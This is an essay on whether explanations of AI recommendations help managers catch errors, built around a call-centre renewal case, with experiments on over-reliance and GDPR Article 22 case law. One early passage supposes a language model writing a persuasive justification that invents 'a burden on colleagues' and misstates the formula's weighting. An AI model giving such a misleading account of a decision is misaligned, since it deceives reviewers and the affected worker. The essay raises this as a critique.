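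Providers can build systems that test their own explanations against altered cases. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes one such tool for reviewing suspected money laundering. It scored 0.76 for properly updating its explanations when key evidence disappeared, compared with 0.57 for a version that only retrieved evidence.

### A fluent paragraph about the wrong absences

Suppose the call centre adds a language model to its system. The formula still makes the recommendation, and the language model receives the agent's record, the team averages and the words "do not renew". It writes: "With 11 days of absence against a team average of 4, the agent has shown a pattern of unreliability that places a burden on colleagues. Long handling times add to this concern."

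Asking the language model to quote the record removes part of this problem. The record contains the 11 days and the average of 4, but nothing about a burden on colleagues, and a total can't show a pattern. The paragraph also misrepresents the formula by putting absence first, when handling time counted for nearly twice as much. The language model perhaps chose this order because unreliability makes a more persuasive case for letting someone go.

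A more faithful paragraph would still not help the agent, because eight of the 11 days are recording errors. The quotation check can't detect this because the false figure is in the file, and neither can twenty repeated runs, which would all use the same figure. The team leader has to compare the figure with the shift records, which the language model never received.

Once the team leader has the correct figure of 3 days, the formula has to run again before the language model does. If only the language model runs again, it still receives "do not renew" and will probably write an equally fluent paragraph about handling times. With the corrected figure, the formula recommends renewal, and the language model then has to justify that. It may well describe the same 9.4 minutes per call as a sign of patience with customers.

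## Whether explanations lead managers to override

The call centre team leader could now have a bar chart, several counterfactuals and a fluent paragraph on the screen. Researchers have tested whether such explanations change people's decisions, but their experiments measure different outcomes.

An explanation could help the team leader understand the system, and it could also make them more willing to accept good advice or to reject bad advice. Only a greater willingness to reject bad advice would save this agent's contract. A manager who approves every recommendation accepts all the good advice and rejects none of the bad. An experiment that counts only how often people agree with the software therefore can't show whether an explanation is useful or merely persuasive. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

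### HR managers who felt better informed

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) tested 410 human-resources (HR) managers in Germany on a recruiting dashboard copied from a commercial product. The dashboard ranked applicants without explaining how. Its top applicant had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than people further down the list. Every manager first assessed this plain version and then a version with one of three additions: a list of important features, a counterfactual, or a summary of the model's ranking criteria.

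The managers liked all three additions. Their average ratings for qualities such as trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, from about 3. The gains were statistically significant only among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high.

Kalff and Simbeck measured actual understanding with five factual statements about the dashboard, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". Managers could answer yes, no or "you can't tell", so random guessing would average 1.67 correct answers. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after each addition, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

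| Addition | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The summary of ranking criteria raised the managers' opinion of the dashboard but lowered their scores at every level of AI knowledge. Perhaps it made them feel able to answer questions whose right answer was "you can't tell". The one large improvement is doubtful because that group scored 1.98 before seeing any explanation, well below the other two groups with high AI knowledge, so some of its gain is probably regression to the mean. The experiment also had no group that saw the plain dashboard twice, so practice or fatigue may account for part of any change.

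This experiment shows that managers can feel better informed without being so, which is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys about explanations. But nobody in it accepted or rejected a recommendation, so it doesn't show what the managers would have done with a bad ranking.

### Biased advice with the bias on display

An older experiment, from 2023, did measure decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 HR and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The HR professionals chose between applicants who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to and earned more if the borrower had paid back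 more in an earlier game.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They also displayed a LIME explanation as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. In one example, "male" had two pluses and "female" had two minuses, which gave the professionals a visible reason to object.

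The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, while the generic AI led people to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was reluctance to use the AI's advice, and that people followed it more when it matched their own preferences.

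Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment can't show what effect the explanations had. It does show that people don't necessarily discount a discriminatory factor when they can see it. Participants had a financial reason not to discount it, since the generic hiring model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and wanted more guidance on when to override. They showed no wish to challenge their employer's guidelines.

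Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people followed biased recommendations much more closely. Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates when they were given no recommendations or balanced ones.

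The estimated chance that a participant would pick mostly White applicants for a high-status job was 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the White applicants and 9% when it recommended only the non-White applicants. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its own. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices when the AI strongly favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs.

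This experiment gave participants no explanations, so it shows how people respond to a bare recommendation. The four good applicants were about equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker applicant, and no single recommendation was wrong. The fault was in the pattern across recommendations, which someone who sees only three sets can hardly detect. A team leader has the same difficulty, because forty renewals on one team may look reasonable even if the company's four thousand do not.

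These participants may also have followed the AI so much more closely than the Joint Research Centre's professionals did because the candidates were equally qualified. They needed some other reason to choose between them and had little time to find one beyond what the AI recommended.

### What people do with an explanation on the screen

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants were reading an explanation by hiding in it an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

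The participants predicted whether university students would finish their degrees. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, with highlighted data, with a bar chart or with text. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each, and the AI was right in about 73% of cases.

The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent only about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Deciding faster is a sensible way to save effort, and the participants who did so were no less accurate. But it also means that an explanation is least likely to correct a manager's mistake when the AI's recommendation contains the same mistake. For example, a team leader who has always thought this agent slow will probably not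 read a paragraph about handling times.

When the AI disagreed with participants, a text explanation multiplied the odds that they would switch to its answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, and a bar chart multiplied them by about 4.9. Both estimates are very uncertain (the range for the text explanation is 2 to 22). A good explanation should increase switching when the AI is right and reduce it when the AI is wrong. The next table shows how often participants switched in each case.

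| Participants | AI right | AI wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

For people new to AI, the text was about equally persuasive whether the advice was good or bad. Experienced people who saw a bar chart switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Spillner and colleagues did not run statistical tests on these subgroups, so the individual figures may be unreliable. Still, no kind of explanation clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

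Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the last, so they benefited from the AI's advice. They would have done about as well by copying its answer every time.

Earlier experiments had given reason to doubt that explanations lead people to override incorrect recommendations. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants judging loans followed 62.0% of incorrect recommendations without explanations, 62.5% with feature-based explanations, and 70.9% with explanations that gave a predicted outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians. The clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations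 came with simple, easily understood explanations.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports the newest result, from research by Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. The result similarly suggests that recommendations with reasons may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

### Knowing the system and knowing the case

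These results make sense because an explanation can improve a manager's understanding of the system while leaving out the fact that makes the recommendation wrong, as the false absences show. To reject that recommendation for a good reason, the team leader needs information from outside the system, such as the shift records.

The explanation is then useful when combined with that outside knowledge, but people seem bad at noticing this. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with loans. Participants learned that an AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

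This news should have made the explanation more valuable, because the explanation could show whether the gap caused the label. If it did, the label was probably too harsh, and if something else did, the certificate didn't matter much. But in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers led them through this logic.

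A team leader who knows about the complaints queue could make the same mistake and feel too well informed to check how much handling time counted. The employer might do better to ask, beside each feature, whether the team leader knows anything about that figure that is missing from the system's data. Chan's result suggests that such a prompt could help, although the experiment did not involve reviews of real employees.

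### Explanations people would rather not see

In Chan's main experiment, participants could choose whether to see an explanation. Acting as loan officers, they divided a real $10,000 loan from a private American lender between two unemployed borrowers, one classed by the AI as low-risk and the other as high-risk. About 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% of those offered the explanation chose to see it.

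Whether participants chose to see explanations depended on how the researchers paid them. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, the second group was more eager to see predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations. That gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Participants therefore seem to have avoided explanations so they wouldn't learn that a profitable recommendation was discriminatory.

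When participants saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal split. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. This is the clearest evidence here that an explanation can lead people to override, though roughly three-quarters still did not move towards an equal split.

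These participants rejected a recommendation because its basis was unfair, and they accepted a higher risk of default to do so. This differs from noticing that a prediction is wrong, and it requires an explanation that names the unfair factor. The written reasons that language models gave for hiring decisions often left that factor out.

The finding about pay may matter more to an employer. A call centre that pays team leaders for low average handling times gives them a reason not to look closely at a recommendation to drop a slow agent. Making the explanation optional would make it easier for them to avoid looking closely.

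### The cost of checking

One view of these mixed results is that explanations help only when they make an answer cheap to verify. A manager with limited time will check a recommendation if the expected benefit is greater than the effort:

q × d × (B − k) > c

Here q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and B is what the manager gains by catching it. k is the trouble of disagreeing, and c is the effort the check takes.

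Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, comparing absences with shift records would catch 80% of errors, and catching one saves the team leader two hours of finding and training a replacement. The expected benefit of a check is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 minutes, or 9.6 minutes. If the shift records are in another department's system and take 15 minutes to get, the team leader will not bother. If the screen lists the dates of all 11 absences beside the shifts worked, the comparison takes a minute and is worth making.

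If anyone who overrides the system has to spend 110 minutes defending the decision to head office, the expected benefit falls to 0.8 minutes, and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. Improving the explanation would make little difference. The calculation also leaves out the agent's loss, which is far larger than two hours of a team leader's time, so a manager who considers only their own time will check too little.

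Some evidence supports this view. EDPS cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found in 2023 that explanations were most valuable when tasks were difficult, explanations were simple and people had an incentive such as money. The view also fits the student experiment, where the explanations only rearranged data the participants had already seen. Participants could not look up whether a student would drop out, so a longer explanation gave them nothing more to check.

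The Joint Research Centre's experiment fits less well, because the professionals could see the two pluses beside "male" in a second and still followed that system as much as the fair one. A busy manager probably needs checking to be quick, but quick checking isn't enough if the manager has no reason to act on the result. None of these experiments gave participants a separate record to compare with the system's inputs, so none tested the kind of explanation that would help most with the false absences.

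### Asking the manager to judge first

An employer can also hide the recommendation until the manager has recorded a provisional decision. Spillner and colleagues recount fairly encouraging research on this from before 2025. Green and Chen found in 2019 that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and software. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that people who had judged first were less likely to agree with the AI.

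Less agreement with an AI can mean rejecting correct advice. In the student experiment, everyone in the analysis gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When their answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own about half the time. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. People may become attached to a view because they have worked on it.

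The agent who handles complaints would probably benefit if the team leader judged first. The team leader would start from what he or she knows of the agent's work, and might write "9.4 minutes is normal for this queue" before seeing a recommendation that treats the figure as a fault. Judging first wouldn't help with the absences, because the team leader and the software would both start from the same false record. EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision when a task isn't urgent, partly because this helps to detect over-reliance. A renewal that the call centre knows about weeks ahead would meet that condition.

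### Time, competence, authority and safety in disagreeing

An explanation can't give a manager the time to read it or permission to act on it. EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. An explanation can help with only one of them, which is that the reviewer has the relevant information. The reviewer also needs a means of intervening, the power to override when appropriate, and intentions that suit the role.

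Poland's public job centres show how the other conditions can fail. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A better explanation of the algorithm's output would not have removed any of these obstacles.

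Time is the easiest condition to check. If the team leader has two hours for forty renewals, each gets three minutes, and comparing absences with shifts takes one of them. Review can also suffer when an organisation rewards speed, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees had the power to review the notices, but internal targets favoured volume over accuracy, and many processed them without proper review.

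Competence means knowing both the work and how the system tends to fail. The EDPS recommends training people on real cases of wrong recommendations, citing research indicating that direct experience of failures can reduce over-reliance. Before the renewals begin, the call centre could show its team leaders one old case with a false absence record and another in which the call type explained the handling time. This seems more useful than teaching them how logistic regression works.

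Formal authority to override may be of little use to managers if using it puts them at risk. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because it might later turn out to be right. A team leader who renews an agent's contract against the system's advice is visibly responsible if the agent performs badly, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the software.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists practical measures that address these concerns. It covers whether the job description states that reviewers may override, whether there is a maximum workload per shift, and whether reviewers can halt the whole system over a suspected fault without reprisals. It also includes having more than one independent reviewer in serious matters such as disciplinary proceedings. EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess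 themselves, so it does not bind a call centre, though the AI Act has its own requirements for competence and authority.

A manager without these conditions can still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame to protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs impact to protect the driver. If the false absences come to light after the agent has gone, head office can say that a team leader reviewed the case and signed the letter. Blaming the team leader might be fair if they ignored a clear discrepancy, but it is much less fair if nobody provided the shift records or the time to compare them.

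The opposite can also happen when people shift responsibility onto the software. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability to the individual and 8 points more to the AI. Employers that give their software a name and a place in the team may therefore make their managers less careful.

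In a 2022 critique of oversight policies, Ben Green went further, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask and that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable because a human is supposedly watching. He wanted organisations to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He was writing about governments, but the argument applies well to an employer that buys a weak model and relies on team leaders to catch its mistakes. In its checklist, the EDPS similarly advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

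Green's argument doesn't show that oversight always fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for effective oversight, meaning oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Under the framework, one person intervenes in individual cases, another watches the system's behaviour over time, and compliance staff enforce the rules. At the call centre, the team leader can catch one false absence record, but an analyst would have to notice that the whole complaints team scores badly. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole, but it doesn't rely on one person with one chart to find every kind of fault.

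### Overrides that make decisions worse

Overriding the AI more often would not necessarily improve managers' decisions. The Joint Research Centre's professionals would mostly have earned significantly more by following the AI every time than by making their own choices. They also departed from the fair AI's advice partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. In the résumé experiment, participants picked the unqualified applicant in 15% of all trials, although the AI never recommended that person.

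Overriding on instinct can leave the call centre worse off. If 100 agents each have a calibrated score of 0.68 and the team leader renews them all, the company keeps 32 good agents and 68 weak ones. Its threshold of 0.60 implies that losing a good agent is 1.5 times as bad as keeping a weak one, so keeping the good agents is a gain of 48 units and keeping the weak ones is a loss of 68. By the company's own standard, overriding is worthwhile only if more than 40% of the agents renewed this way are good. The team leader therefore needs information that helps identify the good agents, and is unlikely to identify them by sympathy alone.

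Managers sometimes have that information. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made the decisions after seeing an AI's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when the decision used more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to figures, and less when their own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. In the call centre, this suggests that a team leader who knows the complaints queue is more likely to improve on the AI's recommendation than one who wants to keep a friend.

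The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how well managers review. In Spain, an outside audit found that police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases. Officers may have relied on it blindly, or it may usually have been right, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. A quota for overrides would encourage people to reject good advice.

A better test is to insert cases with known faults, which the EDPS checklist recommends where it can be done without affecting anyone. The call centre could give its team leaders 20 practice files, five with false absences, and count both the errors they catch and the sound recommendations they reject. It could also give half the team leaders the bar chart and the other half the absence dates beside the shift records, to learn which explanation helps.

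## The GDPR and when a manager's review counts

The GDPR gives workers extra protection when software alone makes a significant decision about them. A manager's approval removes that protection only if the manager had some real influence on the decision. The call-centre agent's rights therefore depend partly on what the team leader did before signing, so an employer that tests its managers with practice files has a legal reason to care about the results.

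### Article 22 in order

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision that rests "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule expressly covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal aspects of someone. These include performance at work, so the agent's score of 0.68 is profiling. The EU's Court of Justice treats the rule as a prohibition, so an employer can break it even if no worker complains.

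Losing a job is a significant effect under any interpretation. Official guidance lists being denied an employment opportunity as an example, so letting a contract lapse should count too. Being assigned one unpopular shift probably would not count, but a system that assigns every shift may affect a worker's income enough to qualify.

The exceptions in Article 22(2) allow an employer to fully automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The call centre would struggle to use any of these. Under the guidance, a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make the first cut, but the call centre has only forty files, which a team leader can read. To use the second exception, it would have to find a law that covers contract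 renewals. As for the third, someone who hopes to keep a job can seldom consent freely.

When an employer relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the worker at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The agent could ask for a person to look at the case, tell that person about the complaints queue, and argue that the decision should change. The GDPR doesn't specify what grounds are enough or how the employer must answer. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban have called the right to contest "barely articulated".

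Under Article 22(4), a fully automated decision may be based on sensitive data, including health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. A count of days lost to illness is probably health data. The absence record could therefore prevent the call centre from fully automating renewals even if one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applied.

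Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a manager takes a real part in making it. But if the manager steps in only after the worker objects, the original decision was still automated, and the manager's review is one of the safeguards. A call centre that sends the letters automatically therefore still needs an exception, even if it promises a review to anyone who complains.

### What regulators expect of the reviewer

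The GDPR doesn't define "solely". The main guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data-protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In guidelines revised in 2018 and endorsed by the Board, the Working Party warned that employers and other organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

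The authorities expect oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also expect the organisation to record in its data-protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

A team leader who has to ask head office before renewing against the system's advice may lack the authority. One who sees only "do not renew" can't consider all the relevant data, even if the job description says they should. The shift records also seem relevant because they show whether the 11-day figure is correct, but this is less clear, since an employer could reply that a reviewer may normally trust the company's own files. That reply fails once the agent has disputed the figure, because under the guidelines a reviewer who intervenes after an objection should assess any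 additional information the person provides.

This guidance is influential but doesn't bind the courts, which have to decide what counts in each case.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

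The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers before the decision. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. Later that year, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

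In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers. These scores and profiles can affect how much work a driver gets, though the effect is less drastic than dismissal.

Uber lost largely because it couldn't substantiate its account of the review. The rulings therefore tell us more about why a review falls short than about what would be enough, and courts in other countries don't have to follow them. Still, they show what an employer should be able to produce. The call centre would need evidence, beyond a signature on a letter, of what the team leader knew about the system, what records were on the screen, how long the review took and whether the agent had a chance to comment.

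### When the score is itself the decision

The Uber case concerned people inside the company that used the software. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a score that one company passes to another. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It refused to give details, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

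The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated.

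An employer can create the same gap if an outside company scores applicants for many employers and recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score. Under SCHUFA, the scoring company may be making the automated decisions, although it never rejects anyone itself. If the company only runs the software on the employer's behalf, as at the call centre, the employer is responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the letter. The company then has less reason to be involved in the dispute, but the employer must be able to get the explanation from it.

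The judgment doesn't define how strong the reliance has to be. One measure is how often the manager's decision matches the software's recommendation, although a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the manager checked anything. A court that learns only that a team leader accepted 38 of 40 recommendations might well conclude that he or she draws strongly on the score. The employer's best protection is a written note in each case of what the team leader checked and why he or she agreed.

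SCHUFA also makes it uncertain whether real review always takes a case outside Article 22. A manager might read everything, have full authority and still give the score decisive weight because it has usually been right. The Working Party's guidelines would probably count that as human involvement, but it may still be strong reliance in the court's sense. No judgment described here settles the point.

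### What the worker can have explained

When Article 22 applies, a person can ask under Article 15(1)(h) for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check.

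The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let her understand which of her data the system used and how. Without this information, she could not effectively express her point of view or contest the decision.

The court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the process isn't enough, because a person could be given either in full and still be unable to tell what happened.

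The call centre could not meet this standard by sending the agent the formula for z, even though the formula is short. It would do better to tell the agent that the system used an average handling time of 9.4 minutes, 11 days of absence and a quality score of 82. It could then explain that long calls counted most against renewal, that the estimate of 0.68 was above the limit of 0.60, and that 6 days of absence instead of 11 would have changed the recommendation.

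A counterfactual alone might not be enough, since one about call length would not mention the false absences. The requirement to show which data the system used is therefore more useful for finding errors than the court's remark about counterfactuals, though the remark may get more attention because software can generate counterfactuals automatically.

The words "actually applied" also matter when a language model writes the explanation. If the formula makes the recommendation and a language model then writes a paragraph about "a pattern of unreliability", that paragraph doesn't describe the procedure that produced the recommendation. Sending it to the agent as the explanation would probably breach Article 15, however clear it is.

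A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever trade secrets are at stake. An employer therefore can't settle a request for an explanation by forwarding the provider's refusal, so it makes sense to specify in the purchase contract what the provider must disclose.

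### Whether there is a right to explanation

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it doesn't. Only Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding introduction, explicitly mentions an explanation "of the decision reached". Article 22 lists rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision, but not to an explanation. The three read the duty to describe the "logic involved" as covering how a system works in general, which a company could describe before deciding about anyone.

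Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps the person do something, such as exercise the right to contest. On that view, a general description of the system is often not enough. The GDPR's wording supports the first view fairly well, but its purpose supports the second, because it is hard to challenge a decision without knowing how it was made.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria largely settles this in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court described Article 15(1)(h) as giving a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. It remains open how much detail the explanation needs and whether the right ever extends beyond solely automated decisions.

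Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation covers whatever evidence helps people understand how the decision was made, so it should include the recorded inputs, a way to test alternative values and the uncertainty in the individual case. They connect the uncertainty to Recital 71, which asks organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They also read the right to express a point of view as letting people submit facts that the system never considered. On this account, the attribution charts and counterfactuals that programs usually produce would not be an adequate effort to comply.

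The right to see the inputs has strong legal support, since the Court of Justice requires the explanation to show which data the system used. The case for what-if queries is weaker. The court accepted that information about altered data may be a good explanation, but it did not decide that people may choose their own alterations, so an employer could offer only one counterfactual.

Disclosure of predictive multiplicity has the weakest legal support. The court's wording concerns the procedure actually applied, and the employer applied only one model, even if 7 of 20 equally accurate models would not have flagged the agent. Recital 71 could support a duty to measure uncertainty, but a recital can't create a new right.

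Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training several models and answering people's submissions would be expensive, and that queries could expose proprietary information. They reply that the right to contest may mean nothing without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This is a good argument about policy but less convincing as a description of current law, though they present it as what the law arguably provides.

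The GDPR gives these rights to the person whose data the employer processes, not to the manager, so a team leader can't use Article 15 to demand an explanation of the agent's score. The manager has an indirect claim to information, because an employer that wants its review to count has to give the manager enough information to consider the case properly.

### How real review can leave the worker with less

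If the team leader reviews the case properly, the decision is probably no longer solely automated. The prohibition in Article 22 then no longer applies, and neither do the rights in Article 22(3) or the firm right to an explanation of the logic. If the team leader can't really disagree, Article 22 still applies and the agent keeps all of these protections. The next table shows how this applies to the call centre's options.

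| What happens | Article 22 | What the agent can demand under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends the letter | Applies | The data, their correction and an explanation of the logic |
| The team leader approves forty recommendations unread | Applies | The same |
| The team leader checks the records and is free to renew | Probably doesn't apply | The data and their correction, but probably no explanation of the logic |
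| A person looks at the case only after a complaint | Applies to the original decision | The same as when the system sends the letter |

Where Article 22 applies, the call centre also needs an exception, and without one the agent can object to the automation itself.

The right to see and correct personal data doesn't depend on who made the decision. Even if the team leader's review was real but careless, the agent can ask for a copy of the attendance record, see the 11 days, discover the false absences and demand a correction.

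A copy of the agent's data may include call types, handling times and holiday requests, but not show which of these the model used. The agent needs information about the model's logic to learn that it ignored call type, and a real review can remove the right to that information. The team leader may know about the complaints queue and correct for it. If the team leader doesn't, the agent could be worse informed than under full automation.

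The rule is reasonable in one respect: Article 22 exists to prevent decisions made without human judgement, and a worker whose manager has judged the case has received that protection. But the GDPR doesn't require the manager to explain that judgement. The employer no longer has to explain the software, and the worker may get no reasons from the manager either.

An employer can choose to explain a decision even when Article 22 doesn't cover it. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" in cases covered by Article 22, and the Working Party called it good practice to give the same information in others. The call centre's team leader needs the explanation anyway to conduct a real review, so giving a version to the agent adds little work. The AI Act also gives a right to explanation that can cover decisions in which a person took part.

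### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission's wording appears in a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Article 22 now begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace this with a statement that organisations may take such decisions, but only in the cases that the present exceptions cover. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

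*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban. *Beyond Simplification*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, described it as a change from banning automated decisions with exceptions to allowing them with conditions. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and human intervention a formality.

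The new opening matters less than these criticisms suggest, because "may, only where" still forbids everything outside the listed cases. The change to the contract exception is more serious. At present, the call centre can hardly claim that automation is necessary when a team leader could decide forty renewals. Under the proposal, it could make that claim even if a team leader were available, and it isn't clear what "necessary" would then rule out. The proposal's recital would require the employer to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to prefer a person.

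The Council, which represents the member states, at first rejected the idea. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the amendment and its recital, which would have left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) confirms the deletion.

A revised draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated on 21 May restored the deleted amendment in different words. The amendment again begins with the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions and keeps human intervention, a hearing and a challenge as safeguards. But the draft's recital appears to retain the Commission's looser test, which would make full automation easier because an organisation could automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

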